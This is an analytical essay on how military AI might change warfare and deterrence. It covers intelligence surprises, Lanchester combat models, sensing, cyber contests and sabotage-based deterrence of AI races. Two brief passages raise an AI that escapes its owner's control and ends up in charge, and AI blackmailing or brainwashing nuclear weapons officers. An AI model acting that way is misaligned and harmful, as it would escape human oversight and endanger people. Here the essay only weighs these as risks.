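When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli intelligence already knew about most of their weapons. These included the Sagger, a Soviet anti-tank missile light enough for infantry to carry, and several kinds of anti-aircraft missile. But Israeli forces had not expected to face so many at once, or to face them in such a well-planned combination. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with large numbers of Saggers and rocket launchers, while missile batteries behind them kept Israeli aircraft away. Israeli tanks counter-attacked with little infantry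 or artillery support, and the division defending the canal lost more than half of its nearly 300 tanks within about a day. Israel lost roughly a hundred aircraft in less than three weeks of war.

Some of the missiles were unfamiliar. Israel knew that Egypt had the mobile SA-6 anti-aircraft missile, but Israeli jamming equipment could not counter its radar. Israel's larger mistake was to base its plans on the victory of 1967, when tanks and aircraft had won in six days. Its intelligence officers also had a theory about the enemy's intentions that ruled out an attack, and Bar describes how they gave it more weight than ample evidence that one was coming. American intelligence accepted their view that the troop movements were an exercise and passed it back to Israel, where it seemed to be independent confirmation.

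In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces adapted within days to Egypt's anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles. The operator of a Sagger anti-tank missile had to steer it by hand for up to 25 seconds, so machine-gun and artillery fire could spoil the aim. On 14 October, Egyptian tanks advanced beyond their anti-aircraft cover, and Egypt lost more than 200 of them. Israeli troops then crossed the Suez Canal and overran missile sites, which let Israeli aircraft operate there again. The surprise caused heavy losses, but it did not decide the war. For AI, a comparable surprise might come from an opponent that had learned to use ordinary drones or hacking tools together in very large numbers.

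### Adoption and the wonder weapon

Egypt's early success came from how it trained and arranged its troops around weapons bought from the Soviet Union. The political scientist Michael Horowitz studied this pattern over a longer period in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), with cases that include battleship fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. He explains the spread of a military innovation by its cost and by how much an organisation must change to use it. When both are high, few countries adopt the innovation, and early adopters gain a larger and longer advantage. Britain built the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, but in the 1920s and 1930s the American and Japanese navies did more to learn how to fight with carriers in groups. Adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it, as Jim Mitre also told the Senate.

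New weapons have rarely, if ever, won wars by themselves. In 1944 and 1945 Germany fired some 3,000 V-2 ballistic missiles, the most advanced rockets in the world. They killed thousands of people but did not change the course of the war. The atomic bomb comes closest to an exception, since Japan surrendered within days of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Japan was already close to defeat, and the Soviet Union declared war on it in the same week. The four-year American nuclear monopoly that followed did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs.

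Horowitz's finding may apply less well to some uses of AI. A navy needs years to build carriers and train their crews, but a few dozen people in a cyber unit could use an AI that finds software flaws or breaks codes without reorganising anything else. Opponents would then have little time to prepare. The advantage might also be brief, since the same theory implies that a cheap capability needing little reorganisation should spread quickly. A state would still need conventional forces ready to turn a successful cyberattack into a victory.

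### False alarms

Sputnik also set off talk of a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In December 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have up to 10 such missiles by mid-1959, and 500 two or three years later. Early in 1960 they expected 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four. The United States already had several dozen, and it went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles, partly out of fear of the gap.

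In 1949, analysts had underestimated what Soviet industry could do. When they later estimated the missile gap, they largely assumed that it would build as many missiles as it could. But the first Soviet intercontinental missile was cumbersome and took hours to prepare for launch, so Moscow built only a few and waited for a better design. Forecasts of military AI could easily repeat this mistake if analysts assume that a rival has done everything its computing power would allow.

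In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. The agencies' judgement had some basis. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before and had deceived and repeatedly obstructed inspectors. This history made it easy to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, and once analysts reason that way, finding nothing can no longer change their minds. Generous and colleagues take a similar risk when they warn that a rival's silence about AI may hide a breakthrough. That is possible, but a rival with no breakthrough would also be silent.

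This false alarm may not have caused the war. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* quotes an account in which Democrats in Congress, not the administration, asked for the estimate, and only six senators looked at it before voting. The public case for war had begun before anyone wrote the estimate.

### Whether such failures are avoidable

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that better organisation cannot prevent failures of this kind because evidence is ambiguous, judgements conflict, and reforms weaken as memories of the last disaster fade. Betts also thought that major failures come mostly from leaders dismissing correct warnings rather than from analysts missing the facts. Each remedy creates new problems; worst-case analysis, for instance, would have anticipated the Soviet bomb but also produced more false alarms like the missile gap.

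False alarms weaken later warnings. In May 1973, Israel's military command rated the chance of war higher than it would in October. No war came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, who had taken the danger seriously, afterwards found it hard to argue against the intelligence officers. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm, because an attacker who learns that surprise is lost may call off the attack. Dujmovic (2007), reviewing Betts's *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports that Betts still thought, three decades later, that better procedures would help only at the margin.

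Supporters of reform can point to the Battle of Midway in June 1942. After Pearl Harbor, navy codebreakers in Hawaii broke into a Japanese naval code and worked out that Midway Island was the next target. American aircraft then sank four Japanese carriers (National WWII Museum, *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*). In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl (2013) compared intelligence failures with successes and concluded that prevention depends on precise intelligence about the attack and leaders willing to act on it, more than on imagination or better analysis. According to Air University's review of the book, Dahl found that information was available before both Pearl Harbor and Midway, but only the commanders at Midway were receptive to it.

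Dahl's remedy works better against a known enemy whose plan spies or codebreakers can discover. It helps less with a surprise that nobody has planned, such as an unexpected ability in a new AI model. Israel's experience also supports Betts. After 1973, its intelligence agencies appointed devil's advocates and competed to challenge each other's assumptions, but Hamas still surprised them on 7 October 2023. The reforms may have prevented other surprises, so one failure in fifty years does not show that they were useless. Betts is probably right that some surprises will always get through, but agencies could still make them a good deal rarer.

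### The cases that nobody studies

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from famous failures. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes from Betts's work the proposition that accurate signals are always in the system before a major failure. This doesn't show how reliable such signals are, because historians look for them only where a disaster followed. Suppose that 10 of 100 crises end in an attack, and that diplomats burn their papers before 9 of those 10 attacks but also in 30 of the 90 crises that pass peacefully. A historian who studied only the attacks would call the burning an almost perfect warning, even though an attack followed it only 23% of the time (9 out of 39).

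The same bias affects predictions about technology. Few people study cold fusion, a supposed source of cheap nuclear energy that was announced in 1989 and never arrived, as a lesson in strategic warning. People who look only at cases like the atomic bomb, which arrived earlier than analysts expected, can easily conclude that AI dangers will also arrive early.

A fairer test includes every forecast, whether or not it became famous. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) applied such a test to 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011, each with a numerical probability. According to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014), the unit belonged to Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, where Barnes had worked, and covered the Middle East and Africa. If a probability above 50% counts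 as a prediction that the event would happen, 94% of the forecasts were right. The analysts could not have achieved this by always answering no, because the published figures imply that the events occurred either about 40% or about 60% of the time. The analysts were also too cautious, giving likely events probabilities that were too low.

This is a much better record than the famous failures suggest, but the forecasts covered about a year at most and concerned familiar political questions, such as whether a country would start a war within six months. A high average can also hide the errors that matter. Betts repeats a story about a British official who denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. A study of forecasts cannot include the questions that nobody thought to ask, and a fundamental surprise would come from one of those.

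### The nuclear analogy

Writers on AI and defence often compare AI with the atomic bomb. The strongest support for the comparison is how the Soviet Union caught up. The United States tried to keep its lead through secrecy and control of uranium, but after Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb was possible, and the lead lasted four years. When AI companies release a model, they likewise show rivals what can be done, so the rivals can concentrate on how to do it. The analogy is therefore a good guide to how quickly rivals may follow, though a poorer one to how governments could control AI.

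The US Army ran the wartime atomic bomb project and owned what it produced. Private companies develop the leading AI models and sell them to the public, so a defence ministry is one customer among many and may learn of a new capability when everyone else does. AI models are also much easier to copy than the bomb was. Soviet spies stole details of the American design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. A thief who copies an AI model's files has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it.

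A nuclear weapon also has very few uses, and governments could restrict plutonium without depriving hospitals or banks of anything they needed. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's software can also help a bank fix its own, so a ban would do civilians a lot of harm, and inspectors could not tell a weapon from a product by looking at it. There is also no obvious moment when a country acquires military AI. The fallout that American aircraft collected in September 1949 settled whether the Soviet Union had the bomb, but officials could argue for years over whether a rival's AI had crossed a dangerous threshold.

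## Models of how AI could change combat

The aircraft carrier, the Sagger missile and the atomic bomb all needed trained people to operate them. There are few historical examples of weapons that don't, so analysts use models, simplified descriptions of combat from which they can work out consequences. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) ask what would change if human brainpower were no longer a bottleneck in war.

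One preliminary assessment, intended as a framework for more systematic debate, divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. Each contest has its own theory and evidence, and AI may push them in different directions, so they are easier to analyse separately than the broad question of whether AI will "transform war", which is too vague to settle. A weakness of this division is that the contests affect one another; for example, a large number of drones is of little use if they cannot find the enemy.

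### Quantity against quality

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of excellent but very expensive aircraft. An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million. Burdette and colleagues think AI weakens the case for this policy, because an aircraft that flies itself needs no cockpit, ejection seat or trained pilot. An air force could store such aircraft for years, as it does missiles, and afford to lose many of them. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the Burdette report estimates that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

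To judge whether the cheaper force would win, the report uses a law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Its example sets 300 superb jets against 950 cheaper drones and assumes that one jet destroys drones nine times as fast as one drone destroys jets.

Let J be the number of jets still flying, D the number of drones, and k the rate at which one drone destroys jets. The jets destroy drones at the rate 9kJ, and the drones destroy jets at the rate kD. Dividing one rate by the other removes k, and integrating the result shows that D² − 9J² stays constant. At the start of the battle it equals 950² − 9 × 300² = 902,500 − 810,000 = 92,500. When the last jet is destroyed, J is zero, so D² is 92,500 and about 304 drones are left.

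Under this law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its quality, because each extra drone adds a shooter and also gives the jets another target to deal with. Three times the numbers therefore offsets nine times the quality, and the two sides in the example are evenly matched at 900 drones.

At the estimated price ratio, 950 drones cost as much as about 200 J-20s, so the winning side would also have spent a third less. Previously, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total. The comparison somewhat overstates the drones' cost advantage because it uses the price of a crewed fighter, and the better jets could also fly without pilots.

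The factor of nine is Burdette and colleagues' estimate of about how much more lethal Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was than the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. They treat this as roughly the largest advantage that one capable power can expect over another, but a single case is weak evidence for an upper limit. The equation also simplifies the actual fighting, in which American pilots often attacked the jets during take-off and landing, when they were slow.

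### When the assumptions fail

Lanchester's square law assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit, that both sides fight until one has nothing left, and that neither side replaces its losses. The cheaper swarm wins by a margin narrow enough that modest changes could reverse the result, although ScienceBlog writes that it wins "every time".

| Change to the example | Calculation | Result |
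|---|---|---|
| None | 950² − 9 × 300² = 92,500 | Drones win with about 304 left |
| Each jet is 11 times as effective | 11 × 300² − 950² = 87,500 | Jets win with about 89 left |
| Only 850 drones reach the battle | 9 × 300² − 850² = 87,500 | Jets win with about 99 left |
| The drones arrive in two equal waves | 9 × 300² − 475² − 475² = 358,750 | Jets win with about 200 left |
| The battle becomes a series of duels | 950 ÷ 9 = about 106 jets lost | Jets win with about 194 left |
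| 102 fresh jets meet the surviving drones | 9 × 102² − 92,500 = 1,136 | Jets win with about 11 left |

Splitting the drones into waves makes the largest difference. The same 950 drones lose badly if they arrive in two groups, because the jets never face all of them at once. In the duels, each jet fights one drone at a time, so extra drones can't join until others are lost, and a side's strength rises only in proportion to its numbers. Replacements could also favour the drones, since a factory can probably replace a cheap aircraft sooner than a complex one, and in a long war that may matter more than who wins the first battle.

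Lanchester had in mind streams of bullets and shells, each doing a little damage. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) argues that drones behave more like missiles, which arrive in salvos and which the defender can shoot down. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes devised equations for this kind of combat, which subtract the missiles intercepted from those fired and then count the damage from the rest. Suppose that five warships can each stop four missiles, and that two hits disable a ship. A salvo of 20 missiles does no damage, while a salvo of 30 scores ten hits, enough to disable all five ships. A navy that had easily beaten off every earlier salvo could lose its fleet to one 50% larger.

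Hughes's equations favour spreading forces out, whereas Lanchester's favour concentrating them. Davis, a US Army colonel, thinks each applies in a different part of the battlefield in Ukraine. Where enemy drones can see and strike, a large formation attracts more drones and gets destroyed. Troops have to suppress the drones first, then gather quickly to take an objective and scatter again.

### Testing the models against real battles

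Researchers have tested the square law against records of past campaigns, with poor results. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that data from the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit the law when treated as one continuous battle. The data fitted when divided into three successive battles of about a week each, but a model with constant casualties within each battle fitted just as well. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from that entire Second World War campaign, including air sorties, and found that neither the square law nor its linear version for duels matched the data.

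These were land campaigns, with hills, weather and reserves, and a battle between aircraft over open sea might fit better. But larger, more detailed models have a similar weakness. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, describes a "base of sand" problem: so little is known about how combat works that modellers fill the gaps with expert judgement, then seldom test the results against real wars.

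A planner can still use Lanchester's law to decide what to investigate. In the example, the important questions are whether the jets are more than ten times as effective as the drones and whether the drones can arrive together. The price of a drone matters too, because for the cost of 300 J-20s a country could buy 1,410 drones, enough to overcome jets 22 times as effective. The equations cannot supply any of these values, so someone has to find them by building the drones and flying them against good opponents.

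The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on cost. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small attack drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 successes. One Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones a month. According to RUSI, a British defence institute, swarms of drones costing a few thousand dollars each forced defenders in the Iran war to use interceptors costing millions, and the United States used about half its stock of Patriot missiles.

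This is better evidence for the value of large numbers of cheap drones than for the value of AI. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that people were flying most of the drones by remote control. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that weapons able to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action had not appeared by the end of 2025. Drones also need people to load, repair and reprogram them, and Davis cites research by the British analyst Jack Watling that found automation does not make armies smaller. If that remains true, a drone force will have to pay many more salaries than the price of its aircraft suggests.

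### Hiding against finding

All these calculations assume that each side can find the other. Many analysts expect AI to make that much easier, because sensors have become cheap and AI can sift their data far faster than people can. They call the result a transparent battlefield, where nothing of military value stays hidden for long. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) quotes Christian Brose, head of strategy at the arms company Anduril, who expected hiding to become "far more difficult, if not impossible." Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, also predicts a more transparent battlefield, but adds that this will make camouflage and decoys more important.

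Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND report, thinks AI may do more to help forces hide than to help their enemies find them. He and Marjory Blumenthal set out the idea in a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, in which they imagined "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. Such a system could direct hundreds of decoys, produce false radio traffic and move real units while no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces on purpose if this made the enemy doubt everything else. Commanders have long used such tricks, but success often depended on a few gifted amateurs, whereas AI could make deception routine.

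The enemy would use AI to detect the fakes. Geist and Blumenthal doubt that this would help much, because a detector has to learn from examples of genuine signals. A careful opponent would provide few of these, and could also add the telltale flaws of fake signals to its genuine ones. The detector would then learn to classify genuine signals as fake.

Suppose an army hides 20 missile launchers among 180 decoys, and the enemy's AI recognises 90% of the launchers but also mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers. It will report 36 targets, half of them real. If the army puts out 1,800 decoys, the AI will report 198 targets, of which only 18 are real. The enemy can restore the original proportion by cutting the share of decoys mistaken for launchers from 10% to 1%. Whether AI favours hiding therefore depends largely on whether ten times as many decoys cost less than that tenfold improvement.

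Decoys are getting more expensive. In the Second World War, an American unit fooled the Germans with inflatable tanks. Davis points out that a decoy tank must now also disturb the ground and give off the right heat and radio signals, because several kinds of sensor may be watching it. Tanks stand out in such data, but a single mobile phone in a large city does not, so AI may expose large vehicles while small teams with drones stay hidden. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, by Layton (2021), treats both finding and deceiving the enemy as central and sums up AI's main military use for the near future as "find and fool".

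Burdette and colleagues add a mathematical argument. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, and nobody knows a method for solving such problems that is both exact and fast in every case. This argument is probably weaker than it seems, because computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, and a gunner needs only a good enough location. They argue more convincingly that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

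The war in Ukraine has provided evidence for both sides. In 2023 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, said that each army could see everything the other was doing, and blamed this for the deadlock at the front. Davis reports that drones have halved the time artillery needs for an unplanned strike. Yet in August 2024 Ukraine assembled a force near the border and surprised Russia by invading its Kursk region. Bad weather, jamming and deception still hinder sensors, and Davis doubts that a fully transparent battlefield will ever exist. Kursk shows that an army can still hide its preparations, but people planned that deception, so it does not settle whether AI would help the hider more than the finder.

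American officials also worry about deception. In Tucker's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), they call the information environment "much less transparent" than it used to be and expect AI to make it worse. The stakes are highest for weapons that survive by hiding, such as missile submarines. Geist applied the argument to nuclear strategy in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). In *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), Lin recommends the book as essential reading on AI and war.

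### Centralised against decentralised command

Burdette and colleagues think armed forces will keep what Western armies call mission command, in which senior officers set the goal and local units choose how to reach it. They expect neither of the extremes that AI could plausibly bring, in which a powerful system at headquarters directs every unit or each group of drones decides for itself.

Their reason is that missing information limits a headquarters more than poor reasoning does. Imagine that a drone group finds its target bridge already destroyed and enemy trucks crossing a shallow ford nearby. Headquarters does not know that the enemy is using the ford, and the drones have no information about friendly troops' plan to cross there that night. Better AI would not give either of them the other's information. They would have to communicate, and an enemy will try to prevent that. Scharre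 observed that a remotely piloted drone in Ukraine is useless without its link to the operator, so both armies try hard to jam those links.

Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, reaches a similar view from a different premise. Lacey expects AGI to push war beyond the speed of human thought, so that a commander's main contribution will be to state clearly what the operation must achieve. The two independent arguments strengthen the conclusion, but they have different implications if communications improve. Some drones in Ukraine already trail fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect. With dependable links, the information argument would favour more control from headquarters, perhaps by an AI there. Under the speed argument, people would still set goals in advance, and machines that follow a goal too literally could do great damage before anyone intervened.

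### Cyber attack against cyber defence

Attackers in cyberspace have had an advantage because they need to find only one usable flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Burdette and colleagues think AI could eventually reverse the attacker's advantage by helping programmers write code with far fewer flaws. If the program had only 10 flaws, the attacker's chance of success would fall to 18%. But attackers will have AI too, and if it raised their chance of finding each flaw from 2% to 20%, they would succeed 89% of the time. AI helps the defence overall only if it removes flaws faster than it improves attackers' ability to find the remaining ones.

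Defenders have one lasting advantage. A developer can search the complete code before releasing it, and a flaw removed then is gone for every attacker. This works best for new software. Warships and power stations run old programs for decades, so there could be a dangerous period when attackers have powerful AI and much of the old code is still in use. The theory describes where the contest might end up but is much less informative about that period.

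AI systems are also targets. An intruder who takes control of an AI that monitors a whole network gains access to everything it watches. A cyberattack could also change the outcome of the air battle. Lanchester's law counts each drone as a separate fighter, but 950 drones with identical software share its flaws, and one successful attack might ground them all.

### New weapons and new organisations

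Burdette and colleagues recommend that the US military use AI to exploit numbers, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. They expect the organisational changes to be as hard as the technical ones, because officers must accept heavy losses of equipment and resist adding costly features to every drone.

An older debate supports this caution. In the 1980s, Soviet theorists argued that American sensors and precision weapons were changing war so much that superior troop numbers would no longer protect the Soviet Union. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, developed their idea into the concept of a revolution in military affairs, in which new methods and new organisation together make earlier ways of fighting obsolete. Marshall wrote that "the revolution itself takes place only when new concepts of operation develop". Germany's early victories in the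 Second World War, for example, came partly from putting tanks in their own units, so they no longer had to keep pace with soldiers on foot.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that after precision weapons helped defeat Iraq in 1991, some officials mistakenly came to believe that technology would remove the uncertainty of war. Two decades of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan followed. CSET judged that neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around AI, and that a revolution was unlikely soon. It based this partly on the fact that AI at the time often failed outside its training conditions. That part of the argument has become weaker as AI has improved, but the point about organisation has held up better. Davis cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who doubts that the fighting in Ukraine justifies transforming American strategy.

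Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024, and according to RUSI it built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025. The Pentagon ordered 22,320 drones under its own initiative and had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026. Ukraine and the United States had access to broadly similar technology, but Ukraine was fighting for survival and had much more reason to hurry.

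Large numbers of drones may not favour the United States. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that masses of cheap, expendable drones could help the country defeat a major power with larger forces. Lanchester's law applies equally to both sides, however, so if both rely on numbers, the advantage goes to the one with more factories. Davis asks what will happen when China starts to mass-produce military drones.

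CSET suggests that analysts watch for signs of reorganisation, such as new Chinese military doctrine that relies on AI. Armed forces have to write manuals, form units and hold exercises before they can fight in a new way, and outsiders can observe much of this. A new cyber weapon would produce fewer such signs than a large drone force because it needs little reorganisation.

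## Arguments about deterrence and first-mover advantage

Combat models usually compare two forces that can both keep fighting, but some writers on AI expect a lead so large that the other side could not fight back, even with nuclear weapons. They call this a decisive strategic advantage. If it is possible, the first state to reach it might keep it for good, so its rivals have a reason to act before that happens.

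### From a lead in AI to military dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from statements by its proponents, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The argument has five steps, and critics reject different ones.

1. AI takes over AI research, so progress no longer depends on the number of human experts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. People who expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power generally stop here, because they expect slower progress.
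2. A small lead becomes too large to close. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months might be enough. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubt this because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Others expect spies to bring the leader's methods to its rivals.
3. The leader turns its AI into weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter in the RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a brilliant design still needs factories, supplies and trained users.
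4. The weapons disable the rival's nuclear retaliation. This is where Fearon objects most strongly.
5. The leader stops every other AI programme, by threat or by force. To do so it must first control its own AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that it may not, in which case the AI itself might end up in charge.

Suppose the leader in AI automates its research six months before its rival, and this makes the research ten times as fast. In those six months the leader makes five years of ordinary progress. Once the rival automates too, the gap stops growing, unless the leader's research has kept accelerating. But the leader still has only six months to build and use a weapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. Even if it can do five years of research in that time, it probably can't do five years of construction.

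Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state overpower its rivals in every way short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also remove the rivals' nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks subnuclear dominance is less valuable than it sounds. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger one. AI could still help a state take territory that matters less to its opponent, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

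### Whether retaliation would survive

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy in a surprise attack, because the attacker has to find them first. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed, but undersea sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service.

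The tenfold figure is an assumption, and even a century of research cannot make submarines easy to find if physical limits prevent it. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within short distances, so searchers rely mainly on sound, which bends as it passes between layers of different temperature and saltiness. A quiet submarine can be fainter than the background noise of waves, ships and animals. Better software can detect weaker signals, but only those that reach a sensor.

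The number of sensors needed to find submarines depends on the range of each sensor. A sensor that can hear a submarine 10 kilometres away covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would take some 32,000 of them. If a breakthrough raised the range to 100 kilometres, about 320 would be enough. A scientific advance could therefore reduce an impractically large network to an affordable one, but its operator would still have to build it, power it and protect it from the navy whose submarines it was tracking.

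The attacker must then destroy all the submarines at nearly the same moment. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A single survivor could destroy many of the attacker's cities. Fearon stresses that nobody can test such an operation in advance, so the attacker could not be sure of the 95% either.

Fearon writes that the defender could also use decoys, keep bombers in the air, hide mobile launchers and place weapons on the seabed in advance. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. One of Fearon's colleagues suggests moving missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

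Most of these measures take time. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, and a navy cannot replace its hulls every few years. Much of the disagreement about submarines is therefore about how quickly states could adapt. Fearon is probably right that a state with enough time could restore its ability to retaliate, but a sensing breakthrough might leave it exposed for several years in the meantime.

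An attacker would not need to find a rival's nuclear-armed submarines if it could stop the order to fire from reaching them. A cyber first strike would attempt this by using AI to break into the systems that control the rival's nuclear forces. Fearon expects damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored contact. Damage to the weapons themselves might last longer. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is a small example of a cyberattack that damaged equipment.

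Defenders can keep nuclear systems physically disconnected from other networks and use random codes printed on paper. In Britain, each prime minister also writes sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if an attack has destroyed the government. Such instructions make it pointless for an attacker to cut communications, but they also let a few officers launch nuclear weapons without a fresh order, which is dangerous if they wrongly believe that their country has been destroyed.

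An attacker would normally need ten separate successes to disable ten submarines, but if all ten run the same software, a single flaw could disable them together. However, the attacker cannot rehearse on the real system, and the defender may have secretly fixed the flaw. Fearon thinks hidden intrusions could even make war slightly less likely, because each side would doubt that its own complicated operations would work.

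Fearon admits having no answer if AI could blackmail or brainwash the officers who control the weapons. Fearon also objects to arguments that grant AI any power physics allows, because no policy could withstand them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right, but a navy can't use that point to decide what to buy. Fearon's limits on AI's power are a better basis for planning, although they come from reasoning about known kinds of attack.

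### Fighting now for fear of later

A government that expects AI to disable its nuclear arsenal may decide to fight first, even if no AI ever does so. This would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon explained in the 1990s how rational governments could end up in such a war.

Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.6, and the winner would keep the prize for both periods. War would reduce its payoff by 0.1, so fighting now is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period the rival is stronger and needs to offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then.

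If the declining state's chance of winning will fall by 0.5, to 0.1, a later war would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Peace is then worth at most 1.0, so the state attacks. If its chance will fall by only 0.3, a later war would be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is then worth up to 1.2, so the state waits. The tipping point is a fall of 0.4. The rival would promise a larger share of the later prize to avoid a war, but nothing would make the rival keep that promise once it was stronger.

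If the state's losses from war were more than 0.2, it would wait even if it expected its chance to fall by 0.5. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed any prize in this example, which is a strong reason to doubt that the United States and China would openly go to war over AI. Sabotage carries much smaller losses, so by the same reasoning it is more tempting.

In this calculation, the declining state's decision depends on its forecast of the rival's AI, not on what that AI can actually do. Suppose its leaders think the rival's programme will either succeed and cut their chance of winning by 0.5, or fail and change nothing. Peace is worth up to 1.0 to them if the programme succeeds and 1.5 if it fails. If attacking is worth 1.1, they attack once they think success is more than 80% likely. A programme that was never going to work could therefore cause a war if it looked convincing enough.

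Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the true rate of progress. Fear could drive a state to start a war in desperation, as he says Japan did in 1941. But he also gives reasons why fear might not lead to an attack. China may be content to let American companies reach AGI first, because it could then steal or copy their results and put them to better use. It may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

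Past cases are somewhat reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The United States and Israel did attack Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

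### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use states' fear of a rival's AI to restrain the race. They argue that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for dominance, and that a state that knows this will not try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

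The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly degrade it, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centres' cooling or power supply, then strike the buildings with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The project would be hard to protect. Building underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the project.

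Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could keep this standoff stable by making clear which actions would bring which response, building data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. States could also admit inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report only whether a site is developing a forbidden model. The proposal follows the example of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

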